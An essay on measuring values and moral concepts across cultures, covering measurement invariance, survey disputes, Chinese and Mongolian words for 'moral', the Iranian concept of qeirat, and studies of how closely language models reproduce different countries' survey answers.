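Even a perfect translation leaves the choice of concepts to whoever wrote the questions. The American linguist Kenneth Pike named two ways of choosing them, etic and emic, after "phonetic" and "phonemic". An etic description uses categories that the observer brings to every case, and an emic description uses the distinctions that members of the community make. For example, a phonetician can hear a puff of air after the p in "pin" that is missing in "spin". English speakers treat the two p's as one sound, while Thai speakers use the difference to tell words apart. Razavi and colleagues worked emically when they interviewed Iranians about the occasions for qeirat. Their study would have been etic if they had only given Iranians an American honour scale.

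The psychologist John Berry called a borrowed scale of this sort an "imposed etic", because the researchers who wrote it treated their own community's categories as everyone's. He thought researchers could start with an imposed etic and revise it in each place until they had categories that worked in all of them. Gadamer expected something similar of any interpreter, but survey researchers have to finish revising before they print the questionnaire.

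### What goes into an answer

To test whether a question works the same way in two countries, researchers treat the value as something they can't observe directly but which affects people's answers. The simplest version of the model is:

answer = intercept + loading × underlying value + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when the underlying value rises by one point. The intercept is the predicted answer for someone whose underlying value is zero. It includes anything that raises or lowers a whole country's answers regardless of people's values. For example, a mild translation that is easy to agree with would raise it. The error is everything else that affects one person's answer, such as misreading the question, and it averages out to zero in a large sample.

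Suppose people in two countries care about independence equally, with an underlying mean of 5 and a loading of 0.8 in both countries. In the first country, the intercept is 0, so the average answer is 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.0. In the second, the translator chose a weaker word, which raises the intercept to 0.6, so the average answer is 0.6 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.6. The whole gap comes from the translation, but a newspaper would report that the second country values independence more. An analyst who assumed both countries had an intercept of 0 would calculate the second country's underlying mean as 4.6 ÷ 0.8 = 5.75 instead of 5. Interviewing more people wouldn't help, because the intercept is the same for everyone in that country.

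With only one question, nobody could detect the mistake, because a country that really did value independence more would produce the same 4.6. Researchers therefore ask several questions about each value. If the other questions have equal averages in both countries and only this one is higher, this question is probably faulty. But if people in the second country answered every question higher by the same 0.6, perhaps because they like to agree with interviewers, the results would again look exactly like a higher underlying mean. The test therefore can't detect a bias that affects all the questions equally.

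A questionnaire has measurement invariance when the model holds in the same way in every group. Invariance has three main levels, each allowing more comparisons than the one before.

- Configural invariance means that the same questions go with the same value in every country. Researchers can then say that the answers have a similar structure, but they can't yet compare any scores.
- Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal. Researchers can then compare how the value relates to other things, such as whether it rises with education more steeply in one country than in another.
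- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal too. Only then can researchers compare national averages.

The two countries in the example have equal loadings, so researchers could compare the effects of education but not the averages of 4.0 and 4.6. If the second country's loading were 0.4, half the first country's, they couldn't compare the effects of education either. The same increase in the underlying value would change people's answers only half as much there, so education would appear to have half the effect.

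In the usual test, researchers fit the model to all the countries together, first letting the loadings and intercepts differ, then forcing the loadings to be equal, then forcing the intercepts to be equal as well. If the model fits the data much worse after one of these steps, they conclude that the questionnaire lacks that level of invariance. Exact equality is a strict requirement for fifty countries, and newer methods allow small differences. Eldad Davidov, who has done much of this testing, has acknowledged that a questionnaire can fail even though people understand it the same way.

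Responses to the 21-item version of Schwartz's values questionnaire in the European Social Survey proved hard to compare across countries, so he wrote a refined version, which researchers later found to be approximately invariant across European nations. In 2022, Schwartz and Jan Cieciuch reported on the latest revision, which covers 19 values, using data from more than 50,000 respondents in 49 cultural groups and 32 language versions. Almost all of the values had configural and metric invariance, which supports comparing how each value correlates with other variables in different groups. Ranking the groups by how much they care about tradition would also need scalar invariance.

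### The dispute over emancipative values

The longest argument about these tests concerns the World Values Survey, which grew out of a six-country European survey in 1981 and now covers most of the world's population. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel have used it to argue that people care more about freedom and equality as they become more prosperous and secure, and that this shift helps bring about democracy. Welzel measures it with an index of "emancipative values", roughly a desire to live free from domination.

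*The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) describes an index of twelve items in four components. "Autonomy" depends on whether people choose independence and imagination, but not obedience, as qualities children should learn. "Choice" depends on how acceptable they find divorce, abortion and homosexuality, and "equality" on whether they reject the idea, for example, that men make better political leaders. "Voice" depends on whether they prioritize free speech and having more say in government and at work. The theory behind the index assumes that countries differ in how strongly people hold these values, but not in what the values mean.

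José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested this assumption in 2016 and concluded that, for the most part, the survey's value measures are comparable only among a few rich Western societies. Their test of the emancipative index covered only eleven of its twelve items and four of the ten "cultural zones" into which Welzel divides the world, three of them represented by a single country each. Sokolov then tested all ten zones and found that the full index lacked even configural invariance. In every zone, at least one item had little or no relation to the component it was supposed to measure, or was related to it in the wrong direction.

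The one exception was "choice", whose three items Sokolov found to be comparable across all the countries in the survey. He used a method that tolerates small differences, and cautioned that it was new and its guidelines unsettled. He suggests that the items are comparable because nearly every traditional society had strict rules about sex and reproduction, so people everywhere know what the questions are about. He thinks "Western-centric ideas of political liberty and permissive parenting styles" are less likely to mean the same thing everywhere. This seems plausible for obedience. A parent who wants an obedient child may mean one who submits to orders or one who is considerate of her elders, and the index counts both answers against emancipation.

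Welzel and Inglehart replied to critics in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016). They argued that a measure should be judged by how well it relates to other facts about the world, and that a set of questions may relate strongly to such facts across countries even if individuals' answers to the questions are unrelated to one another. According to Sokolov, they said that their value measures explained 60 to 80 per cent of the differences between about 100 countries in matters such as economic development and the performance of institutions. In a response that Rudnev (2016) posted as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complained that people who insist on internal coherence throw out measures with important and expected "external linkages".

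They also denied that the tests were designed for measures like their index. In the model above, the answers are effects of an underlying value. Welzel and Inglehart say that their index simply adds up a society's performance in four areas, much as a decathlon score adds up ten events. On this view, the index can be valid even if societies that do well in one area often do poorly in another.

The comparison only partly supports their case. Decathlon scores from two stadiums are comparable because 100 metres is the same distance in both. Sokolov similarly points out that adding up answers doesn't make them equivalent across countries. He also doubts that the index is a sum of this kind. If a future survey left out the questions on one component, researchers would probably think they could estimate a country's score from the other three, which suggests that they see all four as signs of one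 underlying value.

Sokolov has two further objections to relying on prediction. First, a bias shared by a whole country will not cancel out in the national average, even if individual mistakes do, as Welzel and Inglehart expect. In his example, people in two countries feel equally favourable towards something, with a true average of 3.5 on a four-point scale. If people in one country tend to choose extreme answers and people in the other prefer the middle, the observed averages could be close to 4 and close to 3. Second, such biases can affect many questions at once, which makes the national averages for different questions rise and fall together more than the values do. However, the effect was modest in the one case where he could correct for the problem. The correlation between a country's score on "choice" and its people's willingness to fight for their country changed from −0.50 to −0.44.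 He expects the problem to be worse for the other components, but he couldn't check because they failed the first test.

His other objection is that a composite can predict well because of only some of its parts. The whole index accounted for about 69 per cent of the variation between countries in how democratic they were in practice, while "choice" and "equality" alone accounted for 66 per cent. Once either of these was included, "voice" made no detectable difference to the prediction. This is awkward for a theory in which people's desire for a say in government helps to produce democracy.

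A measure can also predict democracy without showing what people value, which is what an interpreter wants to know. The number of telephones per household, for example, would probably predict democracy quite well. Sokolov accepts that the index may be meaningful as a measure of how far a country's answers fall from a liberal and egalitarian ideal, which he calls "normative measurement". A researcher who uses it that way is openly applying an etic standard. She can say how far Egypt is from that ideal, but she hasn't yet described what Egyptians care about.

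The argument resumed in 2021, when Welzel and his colleagues called non-invariance an overstated problem. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied that Welzel's team had given too little theoretical reason for treating the index as a sum. They also argued that successful predictions can't replace invariance as evidence for a measure, because correlating scores across countries already assumes that the scores are comparable. This objection is strong, but it doesn't explain why the correlations are so high if the scores are badly distorted. Shared biases of the kind Sokolov describes could account for some of this correlation.

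Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert answered in *Against the Mainstream* that non-invariance is an "arithmetic artifact" of comparing countries with very different averages on scales that have a top and a bottom. If nearly everyone in a country gives homosexuality the lowest score, their answers can't rise and fall with their answers about divorce. The loading will be low even if they understand the question exactly as Swedes do. This can happen, so not every failed test should be treated as a difference in meaning. But the items that passed Sokolov's test were those on divorce, abortion and homosexuality, where countries differ enormously. Psychologists also disagree about this. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) says in its subtitle that measurement invariance is "rarely appropriate" for comparative research.

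### When the questions came from Hong Kong

These researchers were all arguing about answers to the same set of questions, but in the 1980s a group of psychologists tried changing the questions. They were responding to Geert Hofstede, a Dutch researcher who had compared the average answers of 40 nations using more than 100,000 questionnaires about work from his former employer, IBM. He had found four dimensions of national culture. Power distance is how far people accept unequal power, and uncertainty avoidance is how uncomfortable they are with ambiguity. The other two set individualism against collectivism and "masculine" competition against "feminine" care.

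Michael Bond, a psychologist based in Hong Kong, then analysed a different values survey from nine countries and found four dimensions that each correlated with one of Hofstede's. Hofstede (2019) recalls that they were pleased but wondered whether the results matched because the researchers had similar Western minds. So Bond had Chinese colleagues propose the items for a new questionnaire, the Chinese Value Survey, and gave it to students in more than twenty countries. The group published the results in 1987 under the name Chinese Culture Connection.

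The questionnaire reversed the usual direction by asking American and European students to rate what Chinese scholars thought important. *The Chinese Value Survey* (Matthews, 2000) reproduces its 40 items, which people rate from 1, "of no importance to me", to 9, "of supreme importance to me". They include filial piety, thrift, chastity in women, protecting one's "face" and keeping oneself disinterested and pure.

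Four dimensions emerged again. Three of them, which the researchers called Integration, Human-Heartedness and Moral Discipline, correlated with Hofstede's power distance, individualism and masculinity. This much agreement between two such different lists is good evidence that these dimensions did not come only from Western researchers' assumptions. Nothing in the Chinese results matched uncertainty avoidance. The fourth Chinese dimension, which Bond named Confucian Work Dynamism, matched nothing in Hofstede's. Countries at one end of it gave more weight to persistence, thrift, a sense of shame and ordering relationships by status, while those at the other end gave more weight to personal steadiness, face, respect for tradition and returning favours. This dimension also correlated with economic growth, which none of Hofstede's four had done.

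According to Hofstede, the Chinese survey missed uncertainty avoidance because it didn't include the relevant questions, and his own had missed Confucian Work Dynamism "for the same reason". He thought each missing dimension was as important as the ones the survey had found.

Hofstede added the new dimension to his model in 1991 but renamed it "long-term versus short-term orientation". All eight of its values fit Confucian teaching, so a Chinese reader might reasonably ask why respect for tradition now counts as short-term. Minkov and Hofstede (2012), in *Hofstede's Fifth Dimension*, concede that naming dimensions is "a form of art, not exactly science". But they reject Tony Fang's objection, based on the meanings of the Chinese words, that many of the items were redundant. They reply that the survey compared nations, so it doesn't matter how the values are related for individual Chinese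 people.

Matthews's results show how much patterns among individuals can differ from patterns among countries. She gave the survey to 151 ethnically Chinese students at universities in South Australia. Persistence and personal steadiness fell into the same group of values, so students who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. In the comparison between countries, the same two values are at opposite ends of Confucian Work Dynamism. Her sample was small, and some students may have tended to give high ratings regardless of the value. But both patterns can be real, and it would be a mistake to read the national dimension as a description of how Chinese people think about persistence.

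Minkov and Hofstede also looked for the fifth dimension in the World Values Survey. They picked ten questions that seemed close to the Chinese items, and in 38 countries these produced a dimension that correlated strongly with the original. Some of the substitutes were loose, such as using questions about national pride and making one's parents proud for "face". Still, people who had never seen the Chinese questionnaire seem to have been giving relevant answers for years. Researchers could pick out those answers once they had the Chinese scholars' list as a guide.

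### Values that no question asks about

Suppose researchers take an English questionnaire about honour, jealousy and family loyalty to Iran, and it passes every test up to scalar invariance. They can now compare the Iranian and English averages for all three, but they still haven't asked anyone about qeirat, and the results won't show this gap. The tests examine how the answers to the existing questions fit together, and those answers could fit perfectly whether or not Iranians also think it their duty to guard what other people value.

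Trying to achieve invariance can even widen such gaps. When answers to an item follow a different pattern in one country, the easiest remedy is to drop the item, which may be one that touched on something local. Suppose the researchers had asked whether an insult to a man's wife is an injury to him. If the answers correlated with family loyalty in Tehran and with jealousy in London, the model would fit poorly, and the researchers would have a good statistical reason to delete the question. The shorter questionnaire would be better for comparing the two countries but would reveal less about Iran. A researcher who looked into why the pattern differed might instead learn something about qeirat.

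Writing the questions locally reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. An African Values Survey, modeled on the Chinese one but using items proposed by Africans, would presumably miss things that matter in China. The Chinese list was also incomplete by Chinese standards. Fan (2000), in *A classification of Chinese culture*, expanded its 40 values to 71. The students who filled in the original survey couldn't have shown that the added values were missing, because they were asked to rate only the 40.

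## Whether the word "moral" has equivalents in other languages

Dictionaries translate "moral" into Chinese as *daode* and "immoral" as *bu daode*, and bilinguals agree. When Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015), in *Immorality East and West*, asked 16 bilingual students in Hong Kong to translate "immoral", 15 wrote *bu daode* and the other wrote a variant of it. Another 31 students were given a choice between *bu daode* and a word closer to "evil", and all of them chose *bu daode*. Despite this agreement on the translation, people in China and the West use *bu daode* and "immoral" very differently.

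### Spitting and killing

In the first of three studies, Buchtel and colleagues asked 609 students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing to complete the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". Killing was among the ten most common answers from Canadians and Australians, but Chinese students almost never mentioned it; the reverse was true of spitting in the street.

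Perhaps murder didn't occur to the Chinese students, so the researchers included it in the second study. They gave 480 students a list of 26 acts and asked them to label each one "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". In Beijing, 70 per cent of the students called spitting in the street immoral, compared with 11 per cent of the Western students. Only 42 per cent called killing a person immoral, compared with 81 per cent of the Western students.

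The other 58 per cent in Beijing chose "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word", so all of these students thought killing was wrong. A researcher who wrote that people in Beijing "find spitting more immoral than murder" would have used the dictionary translation but misled her readers.

In the third study, 443 people in the United States and mainland China also rated how harmful and how uncivilised each act was. Americans were much more likely to call an act immoral if they thought it harmful, with a correlation of 0.92 across the 26 acts, where 1 is a perfect match. In China, this correlation was only 0.27, but the correlation between calling an act immoral and thinking it uncivilised was 0.83. The two groups mostly agreed about which acts were harmful.

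Buchtel and colleagues connect this with the Confucian emphasis on ritual and courtesy, and with a Chinese tradition of leaving serious crime to the law. A simpler explanation may also be that *bu daode* is too mild a word for murder, just as English speakers would hardly call a murderer "inconsiderate", even though the word is true of him. If so, the students who withheld the term may not have thought that murder was outside the subject of *daode*. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but on either one, *bu daode* and "immoral" differ in meaning.

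Students in Hong Kong read the same Chinese word, *bu daode*, but answered partly like the Beijing students and partly like the Western ones, so Chinese speakers don't all use the word in the same way. The researchers attribute the Hong Kong answers to the city's mixed heritage, including its moral education.

### Four Chinese words for bad behaviour

*Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming* (Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius, 2018) asked whether another Chinese word would match "immoral" better. The researchers had about 350 people in the United States, mainland China and Lithuania list at least five examples of behaviour that was either "immoral" or "uncultured" (*bu wenming* in Chinese). They then asked 110 more Chinese people for examples of *bu lunli*, which concerns proper relations between people, and *bu hefa* ("illegal").

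| Word | Commonest examples, with the share of respondents who gave them |
|---|---|
| "Immoral" (United States) | Killing 82%, stealing 78%, cheating 42% |
| "Uncultured" (United States) | Swearing 27%, farting 27%, picking one's nose 24% |
| *Bu daode* | Being loud in public 49%, littering 47%, spitting 42% |
| *Bu wenming* | Spitting 68%, littering 68%, being loud in public 58% |
| *Bu lunli* | Insulting people 25%, fighting 23%, then spitting, adultery and unfilial conduct, each 19% |
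| *Bu hefa* | Stealing 88%, rape 40%, killing 33% |

Seven of the ten most common examples of *bu daode* were also in the top ten for *bu wenming*. The two American lists shared only stealing. Psychologists and philosophers writing in English often explain "moral" by contrasting it with "conventional", which covers etiquette and manners. Dranseika and colleagues argue that a translation should preserve such contrasts, and the pair *bu daode* and *bu wenming* doesn't.

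*Bu lunli* was no closer a match, since its ten most common examples shared only stealing and adultery with the American list for "immoral". The best match was *bu hefa* ("illegal"), which shared killing, stealing, cheating and rape. The researchers mention the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who argued in 1958 that modern Western morality is modelled on law. They also allow that the lists may overlap because laws forbid the worst things people do, which seems more likely. The overlap wouldn't justify translating "immoral" as "illegal". People can give the same examples for two words for different reasons, so a translator can't rely on examples alone.

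Even closely related words can bring different examples to mind. The Lithuanian *amoralu* has the same root as "immoral", but Lithuanians most often mentioned lying, and only 38 per cent mentioned killing. But their lists of immoral and uncultured behaviour differed from each other about as much as the American lists did, so Lithuanian seems to have the contrast that Chinese lacks.

An earlier paper, *"Bu Daode" Behavior in China and West* (Silius, Berniūnas and Dranseika, 2017), objected that scholars start from the English concept and make *daode* its technical translation. A Chinese psychologist could reasonably start from *bu daode* and look for an English word that means the same thing. "Antisocial" would fit littering and noise, but a quarter of the Chinese respondents also listed cheating, and some listed failing to provide for one's parents. She might conclude that English has no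 exact equivalent.

### A word coined to translate "moral"

Humphrey (1997) notes in *Exemplars and rules* that no single Mongolian term corresponds to "morality" and that people translate the European idea with a fairly recent combination, *yos surtakhuun*. In *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"*, Berniūnas (2019) dates the combination to the beginning of the Soviet era, when the European idea arrived through Russian. But *yos* already meant something like custom, rule or etiquette, and *surtakhuun* means "things that have been taught". The combination now also appears in newspapers and children's books.

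Berniūnas asked 95 people, mostly students at the National University of Mongolia, for examples of either *yos surtakhuun* behaviour or its opposite. Of the 46 who listed *yos surtakhuun* behaviour, 19 mentioned respect, the most common answer. Of the 49 who listed its opposite, 16 mentioned disrespect, also the most common answer. Eight of the 49 mentioned lying, another eight mentioned being a burden or nuisance to others, and only two mentioned killing.

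The Mongolian idea of respect covers more than the English word suggests. It includes not polluting the land, which in Mongolian tradition belongs to spirits. A friend also told Berniūnas that lying to people disrespects them. If other Mongolians agree, an English reader who sees "lying" on both the Mongolian and American lists may wrongly assume that both groups object to it for the same reason.

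Berniūnas calls his account of respect tentative. The participants were young and listed only about three things each, perhaps because the question came at the end of a longer questionnaire. He thinks older people and herders might answer differently. Still, a translator can decide that a new word will mean "moral" but can't control how people later use it. Mongolians seem to have understood *yos surtakhuun* through *yos*, which they already knew. Berniūnas concludes that researchers shouldn't trust dictionaries, and that "moral" is too culturally biased for cross-cultural research.

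### Asking without using the word

The first examples people think of are a poor guide to everything a word covers. People asked to name birds will probably say "sparrow" long before "penguin", but they know that penguins are birds. Only one of the 57 people who listed *bu daode* behaviour mentioned killing, yet 42 per cent of Buchtel's Beijing students were willing to call killing *bu daode*.

Psychologists can avoid the word "moral" by using a task that Elliot Turiel developed. They describe an act and ask whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it, and whether it would be wrong everywhere. Someone who thinks hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher permitted it is treating the rule against hitting as moral in Turiel's sense. If she thinks wearing pyjamas to school would be fine with permission, she is treating the dress code as a convention.

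In *Are there different moral domains?*, Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa used this task in Mongolia to test five areas from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's list: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They found that people moralised acts in all five. Mongolians may rarely think of harm when they hear *yos surtakhuun*, but they treat rules against harm as more than local custom.

*Moralization East and West* compares Chinese, American and Lithuanian participants in a similar way. Dranseika and colleagues report that Chinese participants were more likely than Americans to moralise acts that Western psychologists usually call conventional. This difference appears even without the word *daode*, so it isn't just a matter of vocabulary.

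The philosopher Edouard Machery draws a stronger conclusion from vocabulary, that morality as a separate category is a product of particular historical circumstances. He relies on Wierzbicka's finding that languages generally have words for "good", "bad" and "ought", though many have none for "moral". If people everywhere naturally separated moral norms from others, he argues, every language would have a word for the distinction. But people can make distinctions they have no words for. Many languages use one word for blue and green, and their speakers can still tell the two colors apart. Machery therefore needs evidence from tasks like Turiel's, and on these the Mongolian and Chinese participants do seem to distinguish moral norms from others in some way, though they draw the line in a different place.

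### Qeirat and the five moral foundations

Haidt's five areas are also the basis of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, one of the best-known measures of people's moral values. *Foundations of morality in Iran* tested a Persian translation of it, then interviewed Iranians about their moral values and built new measures from their answers. The project had six studies and 1,945 participants. The paper concluded that *qeirat* was a moral foundation in Iran beyond the questionnaire's five.

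The questionnaire has other problems outside the West. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review from January 2026, reports that the questionnaire's five-part structure failed in a study of 27 countries. A comparison of Iranians and Americans also found that it lacked measurement invariance. A 2023 revision, which the review rates more highly, divides fairness into equality and proportionality. This division should help with comparisons, but it doesn't add a question about *qeirat*.

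A sceptic could say that *qeirat* is a local mixture of loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers could test this by checking whether Iranians' views about *qeirat* predict anything about them that their scores on the five foundations don't. Even if those views predict nothing more, listing the three values wouldn't explain why people care about *qeirat*.

Psychologists also disagree about what kind of thing *qeirat* is. *Foundations of morality in Iran* treats it as a set of values, which people can hold more or less strongly. *Gheirat as a Complex Emotional Reaction to Relational Boundary Violations*, based on four studies of 1,107 Iranian adults, treats it as an experience in which a person typically feels responsible, but also insecure, hostile, afraid of what others will think and low in self-worth. A phrase like "guarding and protectiveness" hardly conveys these last feelings. The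 Tehran students in *Recognition The concept of Gheirat In Students' Attitude* reported both positive and negative emotions when they heard the word.

The Persian word covers both the value and the feeling, much as "pride" does in English. But each group of psychologists had to choose a category from psychology before it could measure anything, and someone who read only one of the studies would learn only half of the concept.

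Even so, Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues (2021) found that Iranians and Americans make mostly similar moral judgments about everyday dilemmas.

### Ordinary words in 41 languages

In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (2020), Bill Thompson, Seán Roberts and Gary Lupyan tested how closely ordinary words match across languages. They took words for 1,010 common meanings in 41 languages and used large collections of text to find each word's neighbours, the other words people use in similar contexts. An English word and its translation are well aligned if they have the same neighbours.

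Words for numbers, quantities and family relations aligned best. Words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts aligned much less well. Alignment was closer between languages whose speakers lived near one another, had similar cultures or spoke related languages.

Low alignment doesn't necessarily mean that people apply the words to different things. English and Finnish speakers could agree about which animals are reindeer and still write about them quite differently, because far more Finns have herded or eaten them. Like free-listing, the method measures associations. The results cover everyday vocabulary, so they provide little direct evidence about moral terms. But if the words for ordinary actions and tools vary this much in their associations, it isn't surprising that "moral" does too.

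### Cooperation in the ethnographic record

The best-known recent evidence for shared moral content is *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019) by Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Austin Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse. They hold that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, and predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour:

- helping relatives
- helping one's group
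- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources
- respecting other people's property

To test this, Curry and his colleagues read passages about ethics in ethnographies of 60 societies and noted whenever people judged one of these seven behaviours good or bad. They found 962 such judgments, and in 961 of them people judged the behaviour good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of anyone. The researchers suggested that bravery had outweighed respect for property. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most of the societies, in every region of the world.

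The theory could have failed this test. If many peoples had thought it wicked to help their brothers or return a favour, some ethnographers would surely have reported it. The result also fits the Chinese findings better than it may seem to, because the Beijing students all condemned killing, and Curry's team was studying what people approve or disapprove of, not which acts they describe with a local word for "moral".

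The ethnographies show less clearly that people share the seven *categories*. The coders started with these categories and looked for behaviour that fitted them. If a coder reads that Iranians admire a man who confronts a driver for insulting his wife, she can record this under helping relatives, and perhaps under bravery. She would also record an Englishman's approval of lending money to his sister under helping relatives. Both entries are correct, and together they support the claim that Iranians and English people value helping their families. But they leave out the idea that an insult to a man's wife is also an injury to him.

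Before the coders read the passages, an ethnographer had put the society's judgments into words such as "good" and "duty", and an archivist had decided which passages were about ethics. Asad's complaint that ethnographers have the final say about what people mean therefore applies to the coders' evidence too. The principle of charity may have made the agreement look closer than it was, because an ethnographer who expects people to approve of kindness to relatives will hesitate to translate the word they use to judge it as "bad". This probably can't account for 961 cases out of 962, since ethnographers were willing to report practices that shocked their readers, but it could more easily have hidden differences in why people approved.

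Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work to 256 societies in *Moral Universals* (2024). They listed English words associated with each of the seven behaviours and used a computer to count them in ethnographic passages about morality. They again found most of the seven in most societies, with small differences between regions and ways of making a living, and their counts agreed with the earlier coding by hand. This makes it less likely that the first result depended on the choice of 60 societies or on the judgment of a few coders. But counting the word "brave" doesn't show whether it translates a local term or is the ethnographer's own comment, and adding more societies doesn't solve this problem.

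Asking people directly lets them speak for themselves instead of through an ethnographer. *Morality-as-Cooperation Theory in Iran* tested a Persian translation of a questionnaire about the seven behaviours on 552 people, and a set of short stories about violations on another 342. The participants could still answer only about those seven behaviours.

To find out whether the categories themselves are shared, researchers could write acts on cards and ask people to put the ones they think belong together into piles. Cognitive anthropologists already use this method and call it pile sorting. If people in many countries made piles close to Curry's seven without prompting, that would be strong evidence that they share his categories. The lists that Dranseika and colleagues collected suggest that Chinese participants might instead make one pile for behaviour in public, one for the family and one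 for the police.

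## How well language models reproduce the values of known groups

Surveys and card-sorting studies need many willing participants. Since about 2023, researchers have also been asking language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, survey questions to see which people's answers the models' answers resemble. Some companies already sell simulated participants as substitutes for real ones. If a model could answer a questionnaire as people in Tehran would, a researcher might use it before, or instead of, interviewing people there. For groups that surveys already cover, researchers can compare the model's answers with the ones people gave.

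### How researchers score a model's answers

Developers train a language model mainly by having it predict the next word in a huge collection of web pages, books and other writing, much of it in English. They usually then use human ratings to make it more likely to give the kinds of answers that raters preferred. A user's prompt may name a group, as in "How would someone from Russia answer this question?" The model replies with words that its training makes likely to follow that prompt.

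Researchers ask a model the survey question as it stands, tell it to answer as a member of some group, or ask it what people in that group believe. These methods can give different results. For example, a model may give one answer when told to respond as an Iranian and another when asked what Iranians think. To get percentages, researchers either ask the same question many times or use the probability the model assigns to each option.

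Suppose 60 per cent of a group say that an act is always wrong, 30 per cent that it is sometimes wrong and 10 per cent that it is never wrong. The model predicts 40, 40 and 20 per cent. The total variation distance is half the sum of the gaps:

½ × (|0.60 − 0.40| + |0.30 − 0.40| + |0.10 − 0.20|) = ½ × 0.40 = 0.20

This means a fifth of the predicted answers would have to change to match the group's. A score of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 means the two sets of answers don't overlap.

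Total variation distance ignores the order of the options, so mistaking "always wrong" for "never wrong" counts no more than mistaking it for "sometimes wrong". An ordered distance corrects this by comparing cumulative shares, which add up the answers from one end of the scale. The group's cumulative shares are 0.60, 0.90 and 1.00, and the model's are 0.40, 0.80 and 1.00. The gaps are 0.20, 0.10 and 0, so the ordered distance is 0.30. This means the predicted answers would have to move an average of 0.30 of a step along the scale to match the group's.

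| Prediction for a group that answers 60/30/10 | Total variation distance | Ordered distance |
|---|---|---|
| 40/40/20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 40/30/30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 100/0/0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A model that always gives the group's most common answer would produce the last row. It is right about what most members think, but it scores worst on both measures because it leaves out the members who disagree.

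### Naming a country in the prompt

The AI company Anthropic ran one of the first large tests on a model of its own, using 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*). Most of the model's training text was in English, and most of its raters were North Americans. When asked the questions as written, the model gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

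Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Naming a country in the prompt worked better overall, but it could produce a large error on a particular question. About 31 per cent of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, and 42 per cent said it was acceptable. With no country in the prompt, the model assigned "unacceptable" a probability of less than 1 per cent. With Russia in the prompt, it assigned 74 per cent to "unacceptable" and 0.5 per cent to "acceptable". Naming the country therefore changed a 30-point underestimate of the "unacceptable" share into a 43-point overestimate.

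The model explained this answer by citing traditional Russian family values and Orthodox Christianity. A foreigner with a general impression of Russia might have said the same. In Gadamer's terms, the answer looks like a first guess that no Russian has had a chance to correct.

Mohammad Atari, who had earlier led the study that called *qeirat* a moral foundation, objected to claims that models respond as "humans" do. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses to each question from OpenAI's GPT and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The more a nation differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of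 −0.70.

They also asked GPT to list ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly listed personal traits, as people in Western countries tend to, while people elsewhere more often mention family ties and social roles. So GPT's description of the average person was also rather Western.

Yan Tao and colleagues reached a similar result for five GPT models in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023). The models' answers were closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country usually improved the match, but for 19 to 29 per cent of countries and territories it had no effect or made the match worse.

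Most newer models still lean the same way. According to the investor Tunguz, *The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 leading models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash. Most landed on the self-expression and individualism side of the survey's map, but they were surprisingly far apart.

### What a correlation of 0.90 can hide

Studies that ask models what people in a country believe have reported much better results. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) tested 20 models against the World Values Survey in 55 countries and a Pew survey in 39. Their prompt told the model to recall a country's norms on a topic such as divorce, reason about whether the behaviour was acceptable in that culture, and give a score from −1 to 1. They averaged the scores from five attempts and compared the result with the survey's national average. On the World Values Survey,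 the correlation was 0.90 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.89 for both GPT-4o and Gemini Pro. The lowest correlation was 0.67, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

These figures are high, but a model can achieve a high correlation without capturing how countries differ. Suppose the average score for stealing is −0.9 in one country and −0.7 in another, and the averages for divorce are 0.1 and 0.5. A model that gave −0.8 for stealing and 0.3 for divorce in both countries would have a correlation of 0.96 with the survey, simply because people in both countries object to stealing more than to divorce. Mohammadi and colleagues pooled 1,045 combinations of country and topic, so their correlation of 0.90 probably comes partly from differences between topics that many countries share. Correlating the scores for one topic at a time would better test whether a model captures differences between countries.

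The averages also hid a regional difference. Across the models, the correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest of the world, and it was weakest in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. A model that fell back on a Western ranking of right and wrong whenever it had learned little about a country would produce this pattern, but the correlations alone can't show that this happened.

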